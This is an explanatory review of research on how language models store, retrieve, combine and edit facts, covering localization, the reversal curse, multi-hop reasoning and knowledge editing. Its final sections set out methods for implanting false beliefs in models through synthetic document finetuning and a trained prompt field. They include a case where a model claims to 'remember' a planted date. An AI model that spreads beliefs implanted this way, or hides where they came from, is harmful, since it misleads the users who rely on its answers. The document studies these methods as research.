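Facts and skills also depend on the training data in different ways. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two of Cohere's models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The method approximates how an answer's probability would change if a document counted for slightly more in training.

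For factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, although the sample contained many of the intermediate results. Documents that influenced one question about the slope of a line tended to influence the others too, and many of them gave the formula for the slope or computer code to calculate it. A document's influence on one factual question mostly did not predict its influence on another.

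The findings of Ruis and colleagues support a difference in how models learn facts and mathematical procedures, but they are weak evidence about where in the network each is kept. The researchers calculated the influence of training documents through the feed-forward weights alone and treated attention as fixed. They also examined only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that matter for reasoning.

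Facts and skills also differ in how much storage they need, because better training methods can compress a skill but not, as Li argues, a fact that nobody can derive. An institution's founding year takes about 9 bits to store if all we know is that it falls between 1500 and 2025. The circular method for addition modulo 113, by contrast, replaces a table of answers that would take about 87,000 bits.

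Other researchers have reported that the capability that fits into a given number of weights doubles about every three and a half months, a trend called the "Densing Law". Li calculated that if facts followed this trend, scores on his questions would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month among models of equal size. Across 100 models, the actual rise was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li partly guaranteed this result by removing any question whose answer a model could work out.

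Li's claim is about how many weights facts need, and facts and skills could still share the same weights. One finding does hint at where facts are kept. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and their total number of weights predicted their factual scores better than the number used per token did. These models may therefore store many facts in weights that are idle most of the time.

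### Evidence against a location for facts

Locating a piece of knowledge is still a standard first step before editing it, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested the assumption behind this practice on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to recall, then measured how well an edit to that layer worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there.

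Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was also little help in predicting how well an edit would erase a fact. The researchers suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute.

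This removes one argument for a fixed location. It is also a reason for caution about the retraining experiments, because feed-forward layers that learn new facts easily may not hold the old ones. The reset experiments avoid this problem because they destroy existing weights and measure what is left. Their results are also compatible with those on GPT-J, since facts could be mostly in feed-forward layers without being in any particular one.

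Dai and colleagues (2022) reported "knowledge neurons", sets of two to five feed-forward neurons that seemed to hold a single fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". The grammatical information was as concentrated as the facts and lay in the same upper layers, so neither property shows that neurons store facts.

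Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered". That word usually comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting", so the neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than a grammatical rule. Switching off neurons for grammar changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their results show that a model can use similar mechanisms for facts and grammar, but not that it uses the same neurons for both.

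*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such searches. The method picked out largely the same neurons for prompts about Paris, Jupiter and gold, and switching off the top 20 made the right answer 8 percentage points *more* likely on average. Changing a neuron can have a large effect because the neuron directs the flow of information, even if it doesn't store the fact.

Other experiments do find narrow locations for facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that reversing the activity of single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B made the model lose access to facts about one famous person or thing, while it still wrote fluently and answered questions about others. The effect was weaker and less consistent in other models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that a single fact depended on small sets of neurons and attention heads,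 but the sets differed with the form of the question.

### What a partial separation means for the three views

The reset experiments give the most support to the view that weights store facts. The networks tended to store random material in a particular place and to reach it through other weights, which resembles Nilsson's memory and the process that reads it. However, unlike Nilsson's sentences, the feed-forward weights give the right answer only if attention supplies the encoding they learned to respond to. A network can therefore store facts separately without making them available to every process.

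These results count against the strong claim that knowledge is inseparable from the machinery that uses it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the old feed-forward weights still worked, to some extent, with attention weights from later training. But the feed-forward layers also do some of the arithmetic, which supports part of the proceduralist view. If those layers are a store, it contains parts of procedures.

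Merullo and colleagues separated weights that many inputs use from weights that few inputs use, and found that common facts fell closer to logic and rare facts closer to arithmetic. Neither "declarative" nor "procedural" describes this division, which gives some support to doubts that the old distinction fits neural networks. Still, facts that no rule can generate differ from skills in that they take up capacity that better training does not free.

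## Can a fact learned in one form be used in others?

McCarthy favoured statements mainly because a machine can use them for purposes that nobody foresaw. For a language model, one of the simplest such uses is reversing a fact. Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman to travel to space was. Many language models can't do this if their training data stated the fact in only one order.

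### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities and gave each a description, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They then finetuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, by training it further on a small set of new texts containing these facts. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first and thirty with the description first, each in thirty wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts are reversible.

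When a question followed the training order, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. Descriptions are harder to match word for word. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1% or lower, and the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Other model sizes and a much larger set of texts made no difference.

Berglund and colleagues found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the child of a given parent only 33% of the time, even though the researchers allowed ten attempts and used only pairs that GPT-4 had produced. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

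*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that language models learn to predict the next token, so reading "A is B" trains them to produce B after A, but not A after B. The rose-and-steak matrix shows how a network can have an association in its weights and still be unable to use it in reverse. Multiplying the rows of $W$ by the sight of the rose gives its smell, and multiplying the columns by the smell gives the sight, (+1, −1, −1, +1). The sixteen weights therefore contain the association in both directions, but the network only multiplies by rows.

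Other ways of training improve reversal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, against 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) improved reversal considerably by training models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The study also found that the models had learned which relations are inverses of each other, so word order was the obstacle.

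A model that has overcome the reversal curse may still store a fact and its reverse separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internal activity of such models. One, a BERT model trained to fill in hidden words, correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about the fictional celebrities. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. In the feed-forward layers, a fact and its reverse produced very different patterns of activity, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its own reverse from steps to other facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two entries. Their tests could miss a more complicated link between the two, but on this evidence the training overcomes the curse by adding a second fact.

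Kirsh's telephone directory consists of statements, but it is nearly useless for finding a number's owner. So difficulty with reversal doesn't prove that a store isn't declarative. A patient reader will still find the number eventually, and models can now do something similar by writing out their reasoning before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Both still often failed to recall these facts, especially when the facts were rare or the questions were reversed, but reasoning before answering recovered a substantial share.

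### When a memorised fact becomes an answer

A model can also fail to use a fact outside the wording it learned, even when the direction stays the same. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in 2023 on an earlier set of their imaginary biographies, which gave six details about each of 100,000 people. After a model had learned all the biographies, they finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked it the same questions about the other half.

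With one biography per person, always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions. Larger models also failed, even one with 682 million weights that had read every biography 1,350 times. What helped was variety in the biographies:

| Biographies of each person in training | New questions answered |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
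| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to predict each person's details at successive points in the biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. So the model had learned something closer to "the person born on October 2, 1996, who grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT, works for Meta" than to "Anya works for Meta". A question that gives only Anya's name lacks most of that cue. This explanation fits the exception, birth dates, which always came straight after the name. The model answered 33% of questions about them correctly.

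When the order of the details varies, the name is the only thing that reliably comes before the employer. With five shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six details as soon as the name had appeared. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one, which suggests that the model had learned to link details to names in general.

These models are small and their training data is artificial, but according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), earlier work had established that small models trained on these biographies store and use knowledge much as large ones do. The experiment also helps explain why models have trouble with rare facts, since obscure facts appear on the internet in fewer forms than popular ones.

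### Comparing facts without writing them down

Even with the varied biographies, the models could do little with a fact except repeat it. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li asked questions such as whether Anya was born in an even month. The model could give everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy, but even after finetuning on 25,000 examples, it failed to answer these questions unless it first wrote the month. It also struggled to give a birth year alone, although it could give the full date, which ends with the year.

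Comparisons were just as hard. After 2.5 million training examples, the models were barely better than guessing on questions that required ranking two people's details among 100 possible values. The reversal problem also reappeared, as the models could not identify a person from their details unless the training text had put the details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models "cannot be used as databases".

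The month questions were hard for GPT-4 because the birth month had to come from its weights. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since GPT-4 could tell, without writing the sum, whether two small numbers in its prompt added up to an even number. Writing "October" puts the month into the text, where the model can use it like any other word it has read.

### Combining two facts

Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires combining two facts, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a certain city. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of invented facts, with each question in thirty wordings. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to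 combine the facts. The test used the combined questions for the other 243.

All the models could recall the separate facts, and they did well on the combined questions if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible reason is that a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. If the first fact is stored in a later layer than the second, the model identifies Hay too late to look up Hay's birthplace. But if facts are stored in random layers, this should cause errors on only about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also tested this explanation by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the upper ones, and accuracy stayed at chance.

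Their own hypothesis is that a network represents Hay differently as an answer and as a subject. The smell of the rose illustrates the problem. The matrix $W$ can produce this smell, (−1, −1, +1, +1), from the sight of the rose. But if we feed the smell back in as an input, every output is zero, because $W$ learned to respond to sights.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned every fact separately, but saw only some of them in combinations. It could eventually answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as the second step in other combinations, but it always failed if it had seen that fact only on its own. The lower layers correctly identified the middle entity (the counterpart of Hay), but the upper layers had never needed to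 look up the second fact. When the model saw that fact alone, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to pass it on.

Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so activations went through the same layers twice. This "looped" transformer could use the same lookup for both steps, and it handled every type of combination.

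Balesni and colleagues also had some success when one of the two facts was real. They taught Llama 3 8B an invented fact linking a fictional person to something real, such as a favourite programming language, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing any steps, although it knew the real fact only about 65% of the time. The researchers could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest it is because ordinary text has often used facts about well-known things as the second step of an inference, but has not used the invented facts that way.

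Newer models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four facts. For Claude and Gemini, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This text carries no information, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. It raised Gemini's score on two facts from 46% to 60%. Google offers no way to switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. A small chance remains that hidden reasoning inflated the score.

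In September 2026 the blog post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared two OpenAI models on 24 hand-written puzzles. In one, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. Describing Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube lowered Astra's score to 70% and Sol's to 0%. Also describing the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birth city lowered Astra's score to 20%. The system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

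The post estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps, against two or three for Sol. It treats Astra as a looped transformer and suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. This explanation agrees with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but the post doesn't test it and uses only 24 puzzles. Still, the failure to combine separately learned facts now looks like a limit on depth that some designs extend, rather than an absolute barrier.

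### The same fact as text and as weights

Berglund and colleagues noticed that models could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, systematically compared finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts with placing the same texts in its prompt, asking the same questions in both cases. On the fictional celebrities, accuracy on reversed questions was near zero after finetuning and near the maximum when the facts were in the prompt.

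Another of their tests used a hierarchy of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of real ones. If all "gruds" are "abmes" and all "abmes" are "rony", the model should infer that "gruds" are "rony". Putting the facts in the prompt again worked better than finetuning, but by a smaller margin. Finetuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts about the same category pointed to the answer. Both methods did poorly when the only fact in the training texts about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

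Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap between finetuning and prompting. They gave a model the texts in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, and added these to the finetuning set. The finetuned model then often did better than a model that had the texts in its prompt. The model that wrote the additions used the facts flexibly while they were still text in its prompt, and finetuning stored the results.

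*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families combine facts from memory and from the prompt, without written reasoning. It used chains of real facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and tested a model's memory only on chains in which the model knew every fact. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names and among sixteen decoy chains, every model combined two facts correctly 100% of the time. From memory, the models did so 37–64% of the time. With four facts, they still did far better from the prompt, where the Kimi model reached 81%, than from memory, where no model exceeded 12%.

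The prompt, like the outside documents that some systems consult, is a good candidate for Nilsson's memory $\Delta$, with the network as the general process that reads it. The network is much less flexible with the facts in its own weights. This evidence suggests that much of a language model's declarative knowledge, in the sense McCarthy cared about, is in the text it is processing. Writing out reasoning steps copies facts from the weights into that text. Once the model has written "Hay", the name is an ordinary input, and the lookup it triggers works.

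Balesni and colleagues suggest that two facts in the prompt are easier to combine because attention can draw on both at once, without retrieving anything from the feed-forward layers. This would explain the advantage as a difference in access, but it would still be an advantage, because McCarthy's case for statements was also largely about access.

Models can't always use facts in the prompt either. Even Kimi combined six facts from the prompt only 29% of the time. In another test by Detkov and colleagues, the models read a list of connections between points. They could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. A network also has to learn to read text flexibly. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's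 birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of those other people. The best model scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and it lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text came first.

Finetuning also isn't always weaker than putting examples in the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models the rules of artificial languages. Finetuning did better than prompting on strings similar to the training ones, and equally well on unfamiliar kinds of strings. Those experiments tested a skill, recognising a grammar, and prompting may have an advantage mostly for facts. However, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar advantage for prompting in a preliminary test with a made-up mathematical procedure.

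### Rules that no training text stated

The strongest evidence that knowledge in weights can be used flexibly comes from cases in which a model works out something its training texts never stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5 on texts that each gave only one distance or direction between a known city and "City 50337", an unnamed stand-in for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked to name the hidden city, the model was right 56% of the time on average across five such cities. It also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

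In another task, the model was trained only on inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as that f1 turns 19 into 6. It could often write the definition, in this case dividing by 3 and rounding down. It could also find an input from an output, though it had not been trained to do so. It learned functions such as x + 883, which are unlikely to be common in ordinary training text. Learning how often a coin lands heads was harder. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, so the model had to combine evidence from many texts. Its stated probabilities were not very accurate, but the researchers could use them to identify which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

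With up to 200 of the same texts in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it did after finetuning, and on three of the five it essentially failed. The researchers had chosen tasks to demonstrate learning from training, and finetuning used many more examples, so this doesn't show that finetuning generally works better than prompting. But it does make it unlikely that the finetuned model answered by recalling separate measurements and working out the city on the spot, so the inference probably happened during training.

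The tasks may explain why these results differ from the reversal curse. A celebrity's name and description are paired arbitrarily, whereas the model had already learned about Paris and division by 3. The easiest way to predict thousands of distances may be to connect "City 50337" to what the weights already encode about Paris, which would let the model use the new name in any task it can do with Paris. That would also explain why Llama could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. If this explanation is right, an implanted fact should be most widely usable when it connects to something the network already uses in many ways.

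The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled to state functions that combined multiplication and addition, and it was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function after another. When each text came from one of two unnamed functions, it usually failed to identify the pair, though it did better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

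## Can one fact be changed so that its consequences follow?

Someone who learns that a friend has moved to Madrid also updates the friend's time zone and nearest airport, but not the friend's birthday. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) named the property a machine would need to do the same. A representation is elaboration tolerant to the extent that it can take in new circumstances without a complete rebuild, ideally by adding a few sentences.

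McCarthy's test case was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the missionaries on either bank are ever outnumbered, the cannibals eat them. The computer scientist Saul Amarel had reduced each state of the puzzle to three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331. When two cannibals cross, the state becomes 310, and when one of them rows back, it becomes 321. A student can write a program that searches the 32 possible states for a route to 000.

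If there is one oar on each bank, and two people need both oars to cross, people adjust to the change at once. But the three digits can't record an oar, so a programmer has to design a new representation. McCarthy's own logical version was more flexible but had a similar problem. One of its rules lets a group cross only if it has fewer than three members. If one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water, the easy way to allow for this is to find that rule and rewrite it so that Jesus doesn't count. McCarthy called this "education by brain surgery", because whoever does it must know the exact form of the existing rule.

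A new sentence may also have to cancel earlier conclusions. Readers of the original puzzle assume that the boat is ready to use, and they drop that assumption when they learn about the oars. In ordinary logic a new premise never removes a conclusion, so McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning in which it can, which logicians call nonmonotonic. He said he did not know how to write a version that tolerates even most of his twenty or so variants, so storing knowledge as statements doesn't guarantee that it passes this test. McCarthy's standard was what people can do with English sentences and background knowledge.

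### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Suppose we want a language model to treat the Eiffel Tower as standing in Rome. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effects" for the further changes that such an edit requires. They give six criteria for what should change and what should stay the same. Applied to the tower, the criteria come out roughly like this:

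| What to check | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Facts about the new location | Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |
| Facts that lead to the tower | In which city is the tallest structure that Gustave Eiffel's company built? | Rome |
| Other names | Where is the "Iron Lady"? | Rome |
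| Other answers of the same kind | Which other landmarks are in Rome? | The Colosseum, as before |
| Other facts about the tower | What is the tower made of? | Iron, as before |

Facts about other things should stay put too. The Louvre is still in Paris, and the population of Poland is what it was.

### What the early weight edits did

Cohen and colleagues tested three ways of editing weights on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights: the rank-one edit of Meng and colleagues; MEMIT, which extends that edit to many facts at once; and MEND, which trains a small extra network to make ordinary training updates more local. They counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact itself, and only questions that depended on facts the model already knew.

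Average scores across the six criteria ranged from 38 to 66%. The edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. They did much worse on logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. After rank-one edits to GPT-J, the model answered 53.8% of questions about logical consequences correctly for randomly chosen subjects, but 5.5% for popular ones. The researchers suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them.

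Edits also damaged other facts about the same subject. GPT-2 XL answered all the test questions about these facts correctly before an edit, but only 34–39% of them afterward. The form of the rank-one edit may partly explain this. Its key identifies the subject and not the question, so the edited layer gives a new output whenever the subject comes up. Meng and colleagues mostly looked for damage to facts about similar subjects, where there was less.

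When Nilsson's robot loses a sentence, it may keep a conclusion it drew from that sentence. Edited networks fail differently. In a sample of 200 failures after rank-one edits to the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases, a non-answer such as "a mystery" in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of consequences. One of their questions asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The real chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. The researchers edited the creator to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow, and moved the university's headquarters to Beijing, so the new answer is Beijing. They began with chains in which GPT-J knew every fact:

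| Edit to GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Chain questions answered | The same, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Rank-one | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

An edited model could usually recite every fact in a chain but could rarely connect them to reach the answer. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the edits were "hard coding" facts into the model instead of adding to its knowledge.

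This is partly because even unedited models have difficulty combining separately learned facts. *CaKE* (2025) notes that rank-one edits and MEMIT change early layers, while a newer method changes both early and late layers to improve multi-step reasoning. If a model looks up the second fact of a chain in its later layers, an edit to the early layers comes too soon to help with that lookup. Writing out the steps should avoid this problem by turning each lookup into a fresh question, but accuracy still stayed below 20%. Recall of the edited facts apparently also depended on the context of the question.

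Putting the new fact into text worked better than editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, which beat the rank-one edit by 29 points on LLaMA. Zhong and colleagues kept the edited facts as a list of sentences outside the model, so someone can add a new fact by writing another sentence. Their method, MeLLo, has the model split a question into smaller ones and draft an answer to each. It then finds the listed sentence closest to each smaller question, and the model changes its draft if the sentence contradicts it. GPT-J answered 38.9% of chain questions this way, almost as many as before any edits. The score fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions, but that was still more than double the score with weight edits.

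### What rational revision would require

Some consequences of changing the tower's location are unclear even to people. Either the 1889 World's Fair took place in Rome or somebody moved the tower afterwards, and the edit doesn't specify which. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that philosophers have worked on such questions for decades under the name of belief revision. In the classical theory, an agent whose beliefs conflict with new information gives up the ones with the least explanatory power, but there is no generally accepted standard for choosing them. Bayesian theories instead assign probabilities to beliefs and update them as evidence comes in.

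Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with model editing, some inherited from belief revision and some new. Suppose a reliable source tells us that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so there is no obvious right answer to test an edited model against. Larger changes make the right answers even harder to determine. If the Moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and called it rock, but few people could say what else would follow. Yet editing methods most need testing on changes to such central beliefs.

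What an agent should conclude also depends on what it believed before. Seeing a green apple is very weak evidence that all ravens are black, because it rules out only one object that might have been a green raven. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unseen objects the observer thinks there are. So a model's surprising response to an edit could be a mistake or a sensible inference from background beliefs that nobody has checked. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or any evidence, whereas a person who heard it would want to know who said so.

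Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from the writing of many people, and it may represent the beliefs of whichever author the context suggests. An edit might then change the beliefs of one simulated author but not the others. If the model is more like a database, the people who maintain it are responsible for its inconsistencies. Training may not have taught the model to revise beliefs at all, since predicting the next word in a fixed body of text never requires it. However, models sometimes learn more readily from sources that have proved informative, which is some evidence to the contrary.

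Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which some facts make others likely, so that questions about the effects of an edit would have clear right answers. For example, a person who studied at a school of architecture is probably an architect. They trained a transformer on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. If 60% of a school's graduates were architects, then editing a person's school to that one should move the probability that they are an architect towards 60%, unless there is other evidence about their job. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones. This was a small model in a simple world, but unclear questions can't explain the result.

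### Teaching a fact through documents

Weight edits resemble the brain surgery that McCarthy wanted to avoid. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, instead trained models on a large number of generated texts that take the new claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed this method further. For the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, it works as follows:

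1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including background and implications.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks of specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them.
3. The researchers finetune the target model on 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without this mixture and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model brings up the claim in unrelated answers.

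The universe context also resolves some of the ambiguity that worried Hase and colleagues. For example, it can specify whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the year or something would keep it the same. But the researchers then supply many of the consequences themselves. McCarthy hoped that a few sentences would be enough, whereas here models typically began to accept a claim only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

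### How deep an implanted fact goes

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training, and they measure it in three ways:

- **Generality.** The model has to use the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance.
- **Robustness.** The model has to keep to the fact when a prompt tells it that its training contained something false, when it has to find the errors in a text that assumes the fact, and during a four-turn debate with another model.
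- **Internal representation.** The activations for the implanted claim should look like those for true statements.

The researchers compared prompting, weight editing and synthetic document finetuning on Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false claims. For prompting, they chose the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a successor to the rank-one edit. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers from the scores.

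AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompted models used the claims in their work but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents usually both used the claims and defended them, sometimes citing details from the universe context to persuade their opponent. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering did not consistently weaken its implanted beliefs. In one answer, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

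How well a claim held up depended on its plausibility. In a separate test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart:

| Type of claim | Example | Could a probe tell it from a true fact? |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, for all five |
| Recent event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, for three of five |
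| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A probe may detect something other than disbelief, such as the many words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents. The models' behaviour is easier to interpret. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but the same model identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

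The researchers also tried training on paraphrases of the universe context. These worked as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the claim indirectly. Variety had the same benefit in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with imaginary biographies. It made little difference whether the documents quoted famous institutions, invented ones or none. A rational agent would take the source into account, so this result adds to the doubt that finetuning engages any learned ability to weigh evidence.

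Slocum and colleagues also tried limiting finetuning to rank-one changes, and the implanted beliefs became much weaker. But when they trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one, the beliefs were strong again. So rank-one changes can implant a fact with many of its consequences. Meng and colleagues calculated their rank-one edit from one sentence and confined it to one layer, and at least one of these restrictions must be a bigger reason than the rank that the edit falls short.

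### A field for facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever someone wrote in a special field at the start of its prompt (*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*). They generated about ten thousand false facts, along with documents written as if those facts were true. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document with its fact in the field, then tested it on facts it had never seen. An answer counted towards the "belief rate" only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the field as its source.

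On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the field contained a false founding date of 1995 for Apple, the trained model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023 and wrote in its reasoning that it "remembered" the date.

These beliefs were weaker under challenge than those from a training run devoted to one fact, both when questions presupposed the truth and when the user twice told the model that it was wrong. Sutradhar and Roger narrowed some of the gaps with further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the field, but they note that training on their own measure makes it less trustworthy. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on about 90% of the facts, but mostly by following the prompt. It usually mentioned where the fact came from,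 which kept its belief rate at or below 0.2.

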